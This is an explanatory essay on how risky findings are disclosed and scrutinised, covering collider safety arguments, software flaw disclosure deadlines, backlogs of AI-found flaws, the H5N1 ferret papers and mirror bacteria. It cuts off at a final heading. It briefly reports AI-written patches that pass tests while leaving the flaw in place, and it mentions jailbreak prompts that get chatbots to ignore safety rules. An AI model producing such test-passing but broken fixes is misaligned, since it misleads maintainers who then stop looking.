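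They worked out that if each collision had a probability *p* of making a slow strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. A strangelet would consume its star and release at least as much energy as a supernova, an exploding star. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years. If strangelets add no more than half that number, *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce 20 billion collisions a year, so the calculated chance of disaster was below one in 500 million per year.

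These are the resulting limits for ten years of running RHIC, with the Moon figures taken from the committee's revised paper:

| Evidence | Assumption | Chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron is as good as gold at making strangelets, and lower energies than RHIC's are enough | 1 in 50 billion |
| Moon | One nucleus must be about as heavy as gold, but lower energies are enough | 1 in 500,000 |
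| Moon | Iron is as good as gold, but only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Moon | One nucleus must be about as heavy as gold, and only RHIC's energy will do | No useful limit |
| Supernovae | A strangelet destroys a star or planet quickly | 1 in 50 million |
| Supernovae | Destruction could take up to billions of years | 1 in 500,000 |

In the first version of the committee's paper, the Moon limits were ten times weaker, so the weakest of them allowed a risk of one in 10,000. All these figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. If strangelets do not exist, the risk is zero, and the Moon and the supernovae would still look as they do now.

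### Kent's critique

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, played devil's advocate against the published arguments. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that the Moon limits disappear if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets, whatever their speed. He also found several gaps in the supernova argument, which Dar and colleagues had called "fool-proof". For example, a strangelet might decay after a second, which is long enough to start consuming the Earth from inside a laboratory but far too short to drift through space until a star forms. Kent did not think this likely, but he objected that anyone who quotes a limit of one in 50 million needs to be about that confident in every assumption behind it, and neither group had argued that they were.

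He also objected to how both groups described their results. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he quotes the committee's first version as saying that the second and third Moon limits left "a comfortable margin of error". One of those limits allowed a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were at their limit of one in 500 million per year, running it for that long would probably destroy the Earth.

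In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at where the committee had gone wrong. If RHIC were nearly certain to cause a disaster, then even on the committee's most cautious assumptions the Moon should have made at least ten thousand dangerous strangelets, and it would almost certainly not have survived. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the Moon would have made about one on average, with a 37% chance of making none. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, but not a risk of one in 10,000.

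Kent then multiplied the limits by the world's population, about six billion at the time. A limit of one in 50 million allows an expected loss of 120 lives, and one in 100,000 allows 60,000. He thought that clearly nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, through radiation for instance, and he argued that a gamble with the same expected loss is at least as bad. Álvaro de Rújula called this multiplication "absurd" in a *New Scientist* article that Kent cites. Kent was using it to ask whether the limits were reassuring on their own, without the theoretical arguments, as both groups had originally suggested. It would be misleading as an estimate of how many people RHIC would kill.

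British guidelines for nuclear waste called for further efforts to reduce the risk of an accident that might kill around five people if that risk was above one in a million per year. Kent estimates that a consistent policy would require the risk of an accident that kills everyone to be well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. He concedes that these standards may be too strict once the benefits of the research are included, and calls his calculation about future people crude. The argument about 120 deaths is more convincing because it relies on far fewer philosophical assumptions.

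Busza and colleagues revised their paper after Kent's criticisms. They tightened the Moon limits, removed the comforting descriptions and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They also admitted that short-lived strangelets could escape the supernova limit, which left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They still found the theoretical arguments compelling. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but records no similar retreat by Dar and colleagues.

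The correction did not spread far outside physics. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the strength of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again or told the press that the case had changed, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original. Kent had also made a mistake, doubling the committee's weakest limit, which he corrected only in 2015 after Eric Johnson queried the figure. The mistake did not affect his argument, but it had been in the published paper for about a decade.

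### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The next big machine was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. By then the possibility of making black holes was harder to dismiss, because advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions Wilczek relied on in 1999, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Nearly all physicists expected these to evaporate at once through a process called Hawking radiation. But some had proposed using colliders to test the theory of Hawking radiation, so critics asked whether it was wise to rely on it for safety.

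Giddings and Mangano spent nine months on the question for *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They explained why they believed the black holes would evaporate, then did their analysis on the assumption that none would. Stable black holes with an electric charge would slow down in ordinary matter, so cosmic rays would already have lodged many of them in the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived for billions of years. Only uncharged black holes could still be a threat. Giddings and Mangano considered this case too, although it would be strange for a black hole to lose its charge without evaporating, since both processes follow from similar quantum principles.

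Uncharged black holes raise the same difficulty as fast strangelets on the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, but the Earth might capture a slow one made by the LHC. The Earth's survival is therefore no evidence that the slow ones are harmless.

So they calculated how quickly a captured black hole would grow. The rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its familiar form to the stronger form. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to do any damage than the solar system is expected to last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the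 distance is. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check.

Giddings and Mangano's paper is much better than the 1999 work. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the pessimistic value, assuming that a black hole would grow as fast as plausible in the Earth and as slowly as plausible in a star. Someone who rejects the theory that black holes evaporate still has to explain why the stars have survived. The paper concludes that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and gives no probability. Mangano, who worked at CERN, did mention a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence in any claim.

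The case against strangelets also needed attention, because the LHC would collide lead nuclei at much higher energies than RHIC. In 1999 Dar and colleagues had warned that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller at the LHC. Applying that factor to their main limit gives a limit of roughly one in a thousand over ten years. They suggested ways to improve the argument, such as arguing that iron is as good as lead at producing strangelets, which would strengthen the limit enormously. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) reports that data from RHIC had since reinforced the arguments against strangelet production. Physicists could collect those data only by running RHIC, which people had also feared.

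Later researchers could build on the published method. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) applied it to a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the LHC, and added previously unconsidered ways that black holes could form naturally.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute raised a more general problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates a probability of disaster, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The overall probability is:

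P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, disaster is still unlikely, and we put that at one in a thousand too. Then:

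- If the argument is sound: 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000, or about one in a billion.
- If the argument is flawed: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total. Allowing for a possible flaw rarely matters for ordinary risks, since it might change 10% to 10.001%.

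A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a very pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physics may do better, but the supernova argument has about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The underlying theory can also be wrong, or the model can leave something out. In 1954 an American bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers' model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

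In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw of this kind in the collider arguments. People can only observe that their own planet has survived. Even if collisions did destroy planets, anyone left to discuss the risk would live on a planet that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years. Their point matters most for vacuum decay, which leaves no survivors wherever it spreads, and less for the supernova argument, since people can watch other stars explode.

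The weakest part of the formula is the probability of disaster given a flaw. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most mistakes in a safety calculation would not mean that the Earth is in more danger. If we replace the second one in a thousand with one in a billion, the total drops back to about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this number should be, but they say that anyone who wants to use a tiny value should have to argue for it. For the LHC, they suppose for illustration that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives and that the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable.

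They argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. Strangelets did have a mechanism. They also apply the argument to themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the risk in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

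"Probing the Improbable" recommends collecting independent arguments, so that a mistake in one is less likely to matter, and praises Giddings and Mangano for doing so. It also recommends that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to demonstrate the danger while another assesses it objectively, with several rounds of mutual criticism. Kent had recommended a separate team of critics in 2000, and later wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. For similar reasons, some AI companies now ask outside bodies to review their risk reports.

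### When nobody can run the test

Publication exposed real mistakes in the collider papers. Anyone could find some of them without knowing physics, for example by multiplying a risk of one in 50 million by six billion people. Finding others took someone like Kent, who could follow the calculation but did not work for Brookhaven. Few people fit that description, and most of those who understood strangelets were physicists who wanted to see the experiments' results. Everyone else had to decide whom to trust. Even the experts took years to notice the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom raised, although noticing it requires more philosophy than particle physics.

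If RHIC had a one in a thousand chance of destroying the Earth each year, an appallingly high risk, it would still have a 99% chance of getting through its first ten years. A decade without a disaster is therefore almost no evidence against a risk of that size. Data on what the collisions produce are much more informative, but they are available only after the machine has started.

Physics also could not settle how much risk was acceptable. Kent and de Rújula could agree on the supernova limit and still disagree about whether 120 expected deaths was a meaningful figure. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, so that the people running a collider would not choose their own standard. Ord and colleagues thought the LHC's safety report should not be the final word, and called for further work by experts inside and outside theoretical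 physics. They also thought the LHC would very likely go ahead without this work.

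## Public disclosure of software flaws

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's maker never intended, such as read other people's files. Claims about flaws are much easier to check than claims about colliders, because a researcher who finds a flaw can usually send the maker a short demonstration that an engineer can run the same afternoon. Security researchers have long argued about when to tell everyone else, because attackers read the same announcements as customers.

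### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

If a researcher tells only the maker about a flaw and never publishes it, the maker has little reason to fix it quickly. Writing a patch (a correction to the program) takes engineers away from work that brings in money, and customers who have never heard of the flaw won't complain about it. Secrecy protects those customers only until an attacker finds the same flaw.

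Under immediate full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything about a flaw at once. Customers can turn off the faulty feature or demand a repair, so the maker has a strong reason to work fast. But attackers can also start exploiting the flaw that day, before the maker has begun on a patch.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the maker about a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed delay. The maker gets time to fix the flaw properly, and knows that its customers will hear about it when the delay ends, whether or not the fix is ready.

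The deadline is essential. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, uses the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for an older arrangement in which the software's maker chooses the disclosure date. Its researchers worked that way for more than a decade, and Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

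### How long the deadline should be

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a software maker that then decides when to release the patch. The maker pays the full cost of working quickly but bears only part of the damage from attacks, for example through lost sales. It therefore tends to release the patch later than would be best for society as a whole. The public body can speed up the maker by shortening the secrecy period, but this puts users in greater danger if the patch isn't ready when the flaw is disclosed.

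In simplified notation, let τ be the day the patch arrives and T the day of publication. C(τ) is the cost of the repair, which falls as the maker takes longer. L(τ, T) is the damage from attacks, and λ is the fraction of that damage that the maker suffers.

- The maker picks τ to minimise C(τ) + λL(τ, T).
- The public body wants to minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T).

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a repair costs $36 million divided by the number of days it takes, so a 60-day repair costs $600,000 and a 180-day repair costs $200,000. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who discover it themselves do $10,000 of damage a day. After publication, attackers do $90,000 a day until the patch arrives, when everyone installs it. The maker suffers one-ninth of the damage. Its cheapest choice under each policy is then:

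| Policy | Patch arrives | Damage from attacks | Cost of repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | Day 180 | $1.8 million | $0.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Publish after 90 days | Day 90 | $0.9 million | $0.4 million | $1.3 million |
| Publish after 60 days | Day 60 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Publish after 30 days | Day 60 | $3.0 million | $0.6 million | $3.6 million |
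| Publish at once | Day 60 | $5.4 million | $0.6 million | $6.0 million |

A 60-day deadline brings the patch forward by four months. A 30-day deadline doesn't bring it forward any further, because working faster than 60 days would cost the maker more than its share of the extra damage. The maker misses the deadline instead, and its users go a month without protection. With these numbers, a deadline that is 30 days too long costs $100,000, while one that is 30 days too short costs $2.4 million.

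The best deadline depends on the flaw. Sixty days might be too short if repairs were harder. If attackers never found flaws by themselves, the quiet period would be harmless and there would be little reason for a deadline. Project Zero defends its deadlines partly by arguing that attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws its researchers report.

Arora and colleagues also consider users who can protect themselves without a patch, perhaps by turning off a feature. If many users can do this, the public body can publish sooner. But publishing sooner can increase the total damage, because attackers learn of the flaw earlier and the other users can't protect themselves.

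### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compared how quickly software makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. It used records from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to software makers, and from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. On any given day, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, responded faster than companies with private code.

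The effect is large and also appeared in a second dataset. But disclosure was not random. If researchers were quicker to publish flaws that were easy to fix, pressure on the maker would not explain all of the difference. The study also doesn't show whether users were safer overall, since attackers may exploit a flaw before even a faster patch arrives.

A later study seems to disagree. Kenna Security, which sells tools for managing flaws, and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to their press release, carried by TMCnet (2020), publishing exploit code (a working attack program) before a patch existed did not make companies hurry. However, exploit code is more dangerous than a description of a flaw, and the sample would miss any flaw that was repaired so quickly after disclosure that nobody exploited it. The two findings are compatible if describing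 a flaw is enough to pressure the software's maker and publishing a working attack adds little.

### Google's 90-day deadline

Project Zero gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users can install it first. Otherwise the team publishes at the deadline, although it allows 14 more days if a fix is about to come out. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

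Project Zero put 1,927 flaws through this process between February 2015, when the 14-day extension began, and July 2025. Makers fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. It also reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

These results are much better than the team remembers getting without deadlines, but there is no comparison group, and makers may have improved for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers prioritised its reports over those without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws, which the figures don't include. The team proposes that more researchers set deadlines, but that won't help a maker that is already working as fast as it can.

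Project Zero believes that publishing the few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. A published flaw is usually only one of several parts an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. This is plausible, but it depends on building the rest remaining difficult, and AI tools may be making it easier.

A deadline only works if makers believe it will be enforced. Google extended its deadlines for ten of roughly 2,100 flaws. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that were unusually hard to repair.

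### Announcing a flaw without the details

Users may have to wait for a fix even after a maker has written it. If a chip company corrects the software that runs its graphics chip, a phone company still has to include the correction in its own update, and the phone's owner has to install that update. Tim Willis of Project Zero calls the delay before the phone company's update the "upstream patch gap". In July 2025 the team began a trial meant to shorten it (Willis, 2025).

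About a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero now announces who received the report and when, which product it concerns, and when the 90-day deadline expires. It withholds all technical details until later. A phone company, for example, can then ask its chip supplier about the repair, and anyone can see how long the repair takes. Willis argues that this will not help attackers, since everybody already assumes complicated software has flaws.

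The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on makers but worried that announcing a flaw without indicating its severity could cause needless panic. He also noted that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The team's public lists give some support to each side of that last point. In Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, as updated on 3 November 2026, about three-quarters of the flaws still within their deadlines were in Apple products. But the team also publicises Google's own missed deadlines. Of the six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix, five were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and two of those five had been reported on 17 March.

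It is harder to tell whether the trial has shortened the upstream gap, because about four in five of the closed reports from 2026 list the date the first user's device was protected as "Unknown". One useful entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows that Samsung fixed a flaw in its image software on 7 October 2025, and that the first known phone to receive the fix got it three weeks later. Showing that the trial had an effect would require many more entries like this, and comparable ones from before it began.

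During the 90 days, outsiders have almost nothing to criticise and cannot tell whether the flaw is serious or even real. But they do know when Project Zero intends to publish the evidence, which makes the announcement more useful than an open-ended warning. An AI company that withholds a worrying test result could also commit to a publication date, provided that the result will be safe to publish by then.

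### The backlog of AI-found flaws

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person a lot of time. AI has made finding flaws much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give outside organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source programs itself and keeps a public ledger of some of the results. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported on an analysis of this ledger by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November the position was:

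| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, including many that nobody had checked | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Of those listed: withdrawn | 419 |
| Of those listed: not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Of those listed: reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those listed: marked fixed | 217 |

Maintainers, often volunteers, look after open-source programs. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's total of software flaws grew by nearly 12,000 in the eight weeks before 2 November, while the number marked fixed grew by 15. Garrity calls the figures damning.

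They are less damning than he suggests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers had patched, including some whose maintainers never replied to the report. That is about one in eight of the 5,087 reports Anthropic says it sent. More than half of the ledger's entries were new since September, so many may have been well within a 90-day deadline. Neither Garrity nor Cornelißen could count the flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own software. Both VulnCheck and Cornelißen have some interest in criticising bulk reports, because VulnCheck sells information about flaws and Cornelißen runs a small flaw-finding service that cross-checks every result before reporting it.

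Even so, far more flaws are found than fixed. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000, because people had to check them. It therefore offered maintainers a free scanning service and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who had asked for all reports, checked or not. Most of the remaining findings stayed secret by default.

Maintainers then have to check the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor ones and nine still needed assessment. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings, and Anthropic says that 94.2% of these are genuine, a figure that counts duplicates as genuine.

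In late October, curl began accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving too many reports from all sources combined. For those flaws, the project has in effect returned to immediate full disclosure. This seems sensible, because keeping a report private takes effort that a minor flaw may not justify.

Large numbers of reports also undermine the case for deadlines. Arora and colleagues assume that the maker could finish sooner if it had a reason to. A volunteer with 45 reports and a day job may be unable to, and publishing the flaws at the deadline would then only show attackers which programs to look at. But keeping the reports secret longer gives attackers with similar AI tools more time to find the same flaws. Garrity thinks the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, shows that other people are already finding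 them.

AI could also help with repairs, but the evidence from mid-2026 is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws, varying the instructions and how freely the models could work. Few patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Some passed the available tests but left the underlying mistake in place, which could be worse than no patch if the maintainer then stops looking. The researchers chose complicated flaws, so models might do better on ordinary ones, and newer models have come out since.

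### When word gets out early

Coordinated disclosure also depends on a small group keeping the flaw secret until the fix is ready. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, partly because it has found that doing so in confidence makes leaks more likely and slows patches.

Suppose many websites use a programming language with a critical flaw, and news of the flaw leaks a week before the fix is ready. Website owners who hear about it can limit access to their sites. The language's developers must choose between releasing a fix they haven't finished testing and leaving the other sites exposed.

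Even a leak without technical details could help attackers who have AI tools, which makes Willis's assurance about early announcements less convincing. Knowing that a product contained some unspecified flaw used to be of little use to an attacker, who still had to find it. If an AI model can search the product cheaply, the attacker can use the announcement to decide where to spend money on a search. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and it grows as searching gets cheaper. Project Zero's announcements usually name only a broad component, such as "Image Codecs", but even that may soon be enough to help an attacker.

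### Where the analogy with AI risks breaks down

Some problems with AI systems are much like software flaws. If a prompt gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, a researcher can send the prompt to the developer, who can test it and block it. A 90-day deadline would make sense here, although a slightly different wording may still work after the original is blocked.

The larger risks discussed in AI governance are harder to demonstrate than software flaws. An engineer can check a reported flaw by running a program. Checking whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon takes a long laboratory trial with novices, like the one Karnofsky described. A forecast about AI systems several years from now cannot be checked in this way.

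Software also has an owner, so Project Zero knows whom to tell about a flaw, and the owner can usually fix it. Several companies may have AI models with the same dangerous capability, so warning one of them leaves the others' models unchanged. If the worry is that AI will make political persuasion much cheaper, no single company can fix the problem.

The most important difference is that software flaws can be patched. Publishing a flaw becomes much safer once users have installed the fix, so researchers can withhold the details for a while and still let everyone check their work later. Biologists who withhold a finding about a dangerous virus may never reach a point when publishing it becomes safer. An AI developer that has let people download a model's weights can't rely on a patch either, because those people can keep using the old copy.

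## Bird flu experiments and mirror bacteria

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes kills people but does not spread easily between them. Until 2011 nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. That year Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each reported altering it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

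In December 2024 another group of biologists published a warning about mirror bacteria. The flu researchers had finished their experiments before most people heard of the danger, so the argument was mainly about how much to publish. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so people can still argue about whether anyone should make them.

### The ferret papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers in autumn 2011. As NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains, the board thought the world should know that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but feared that the details would enable someone else to make such a virus. It therefore recommended redacting the papers, so that the journals would print the conclusions but leave out whatever a malicious reader could use directly.

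The advice was not binding. But the NIH, which had funded both studies, agreed with it in December, and the journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report by the infectious disease news service CIDRAP.

The argument became public in January 2012. The timeline *H5N1* records that the virologist Peter Palese rejected the board's advice, that Fouchier's group and Kawaoka each published a defence of their research, and that flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in their work. They planned to pause for 60 days but stopped for about a year. Board members first explained their reasons on the record on 2 February, according to The Hindu's *'Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers'* (2012). Outsiders had therefore spent weeks arguing about the decision without the board's reasons, and most of them could not read the two papers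 in question.

Later that month, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. They then revised their papers. The US government recalled the board for a closed session on 29 and 30 March, where members also heard a classified security briefing and new unpublished information about how the virus was spreading. They voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They also voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper, once he had made some scientific clarifications.

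The two sides disagreed about Fouchier's paper as follows:

| Question | Twelve members | Six members |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon use it to cause harm? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they seemed to spread and to be as dangerous as the original virus |
| Would the details help public health? | They might help officials to spot worrying changes in wild viruses and to choose vaccines | Not soon, because wild viruses may evolve differently and monitoring was too slow to catch an outbreak before it spread |
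| What about international cooperation? | Other countries might resent the United States for withholding useful information | Cooperation is essential, but its benefits here would probably not arrive soon |

The first row shows a disagreement about what the viruses in one paper could do. Eighteen people had read that paper and discussed it with its author, and still split two to one. The board consulted some influenza experts from the United States and abroad, but most virologists could not help because they had neither the paper nor the briefing. If the board was wrong in December or in March, hardly anyone outside the meeting could have shown which decision was the mistake.

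In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said the board reversed its position because it better understood the implications for public health. He credited this to his group being able to explain how few changes separated circulating viruses from one that could spread between ferrets. He may be right, but he was not a neutral observer.

Redaction also had a practical problem, because it would have kept the full details from many of the people best placed to use them. The board wanted to give those details only to people who needed them, such as health officials in countries where H5N1 was common. All eighteen members agreed that there was a critical need for a way to do this, but no good one existed, partly for legal reasons.

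The NIH accepted the new advice on 20 April. By then the Dutch government was using export-control laws to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported. Both papers came out later that year.

### Rules for the next experiment

The board said that people should consider such risks early in a project, and certainly before a manuscript is ready to print. The day before its March decision was announced, the US government launched a policy under which funding agencies would review current and proposed research on H5N1 and other dangerous germs. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them. It resumed funding in December 2017, with an extra review for the riskiest proposals. The White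 House issued a broader policy in May 2024. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new abilities, and called for the 2024 policy to be replaced.

These policies mostly apply to the experiment itself, so fewer disputes should arise over whether a journal should print a finished paper, but they have not ended the disagreement. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), two founding members of the board, recall that well-informed people often could not agree because they were weighing risks and benefits by different values. Loose use of the term "gain of function" made this worse. People applied it both to routine laboratory work and to experiments that could create a dangerous germ, and the confusion eventually led to accusations of perjury in Congress.

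### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and stretches of DNA. The body breaks these mirror versions down slowly and reacts to them only mildly, so they could make good drugs.

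A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell made of such molecules. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it changes organisms in small steps and would have to reverse thousands of molecules at once. Someone would have to build it. The threat model, much simplified, is:

1. Someone builds a mirror bacterium, and it leaves the laboratory by accident or because somebody releases it.
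2. It finds enough food outside to grow.
3. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants respond weakly and some die of infection.
4. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check cannot attack it, so it keeps spreading.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought a mirror bacterium that infected far fewer species could still do irreversible harm. A 299-page technical report set out the reasoning.

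### From a research goal to a warning

Some of the 38 people who signed the warning had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a workshop in February 2019 where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to support. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. The foundation then awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total for work towards "synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and later the warning's first author, shared in the initial funding.

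The danger had been public since 1992, when chemists at Purdue University pointed out that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. *Wired* mentioned the problem in 2010, but mirror life seemed so remote that hardly anyone followed this up. Glass says there was no immunologist or infectious disease specialist in the room in 2019.

That same year Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky used to run, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt became worried, and in February 2022 he described his concerns over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. They had not considered the problem before and could not reassure him either. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the claim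 that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first had good reason to doubt that a mirror shape would matter, since mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier stages of infection. The cells that first detect invaders also rely on chiral molecules, and if they miss the bacterium, the body may never make useful antibodies. Glass felt ill when he realised where two decades of his work might lead.

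This was serious criticism from people who had something to lose by agreeing. But it was private, and the group had chosen the critics. Before publishing, members also briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and several governments.

Adamala and colleagues said they published when they did because mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would be expensive to make, which left time to prevent it. They thought waiting for proof would be disastrous, because once mirror bacteria had spread, antibiotics, resistant crops and similar defences could protect only a fraction of the living world. They also thought that preventing mirror life would sacrifice little, since chemists could make mirror molecules for medicine without a mirror cell.

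They asked experts to criticise the analysis and send any arguments missing from it. They wanted nobody to create mirror life, and no funder to support an attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that it was not extraordinarily dangerous. They also proposed blocking the production of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but did not want new restrictions on research into mirror molecules for other purposes.

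### What the critics said

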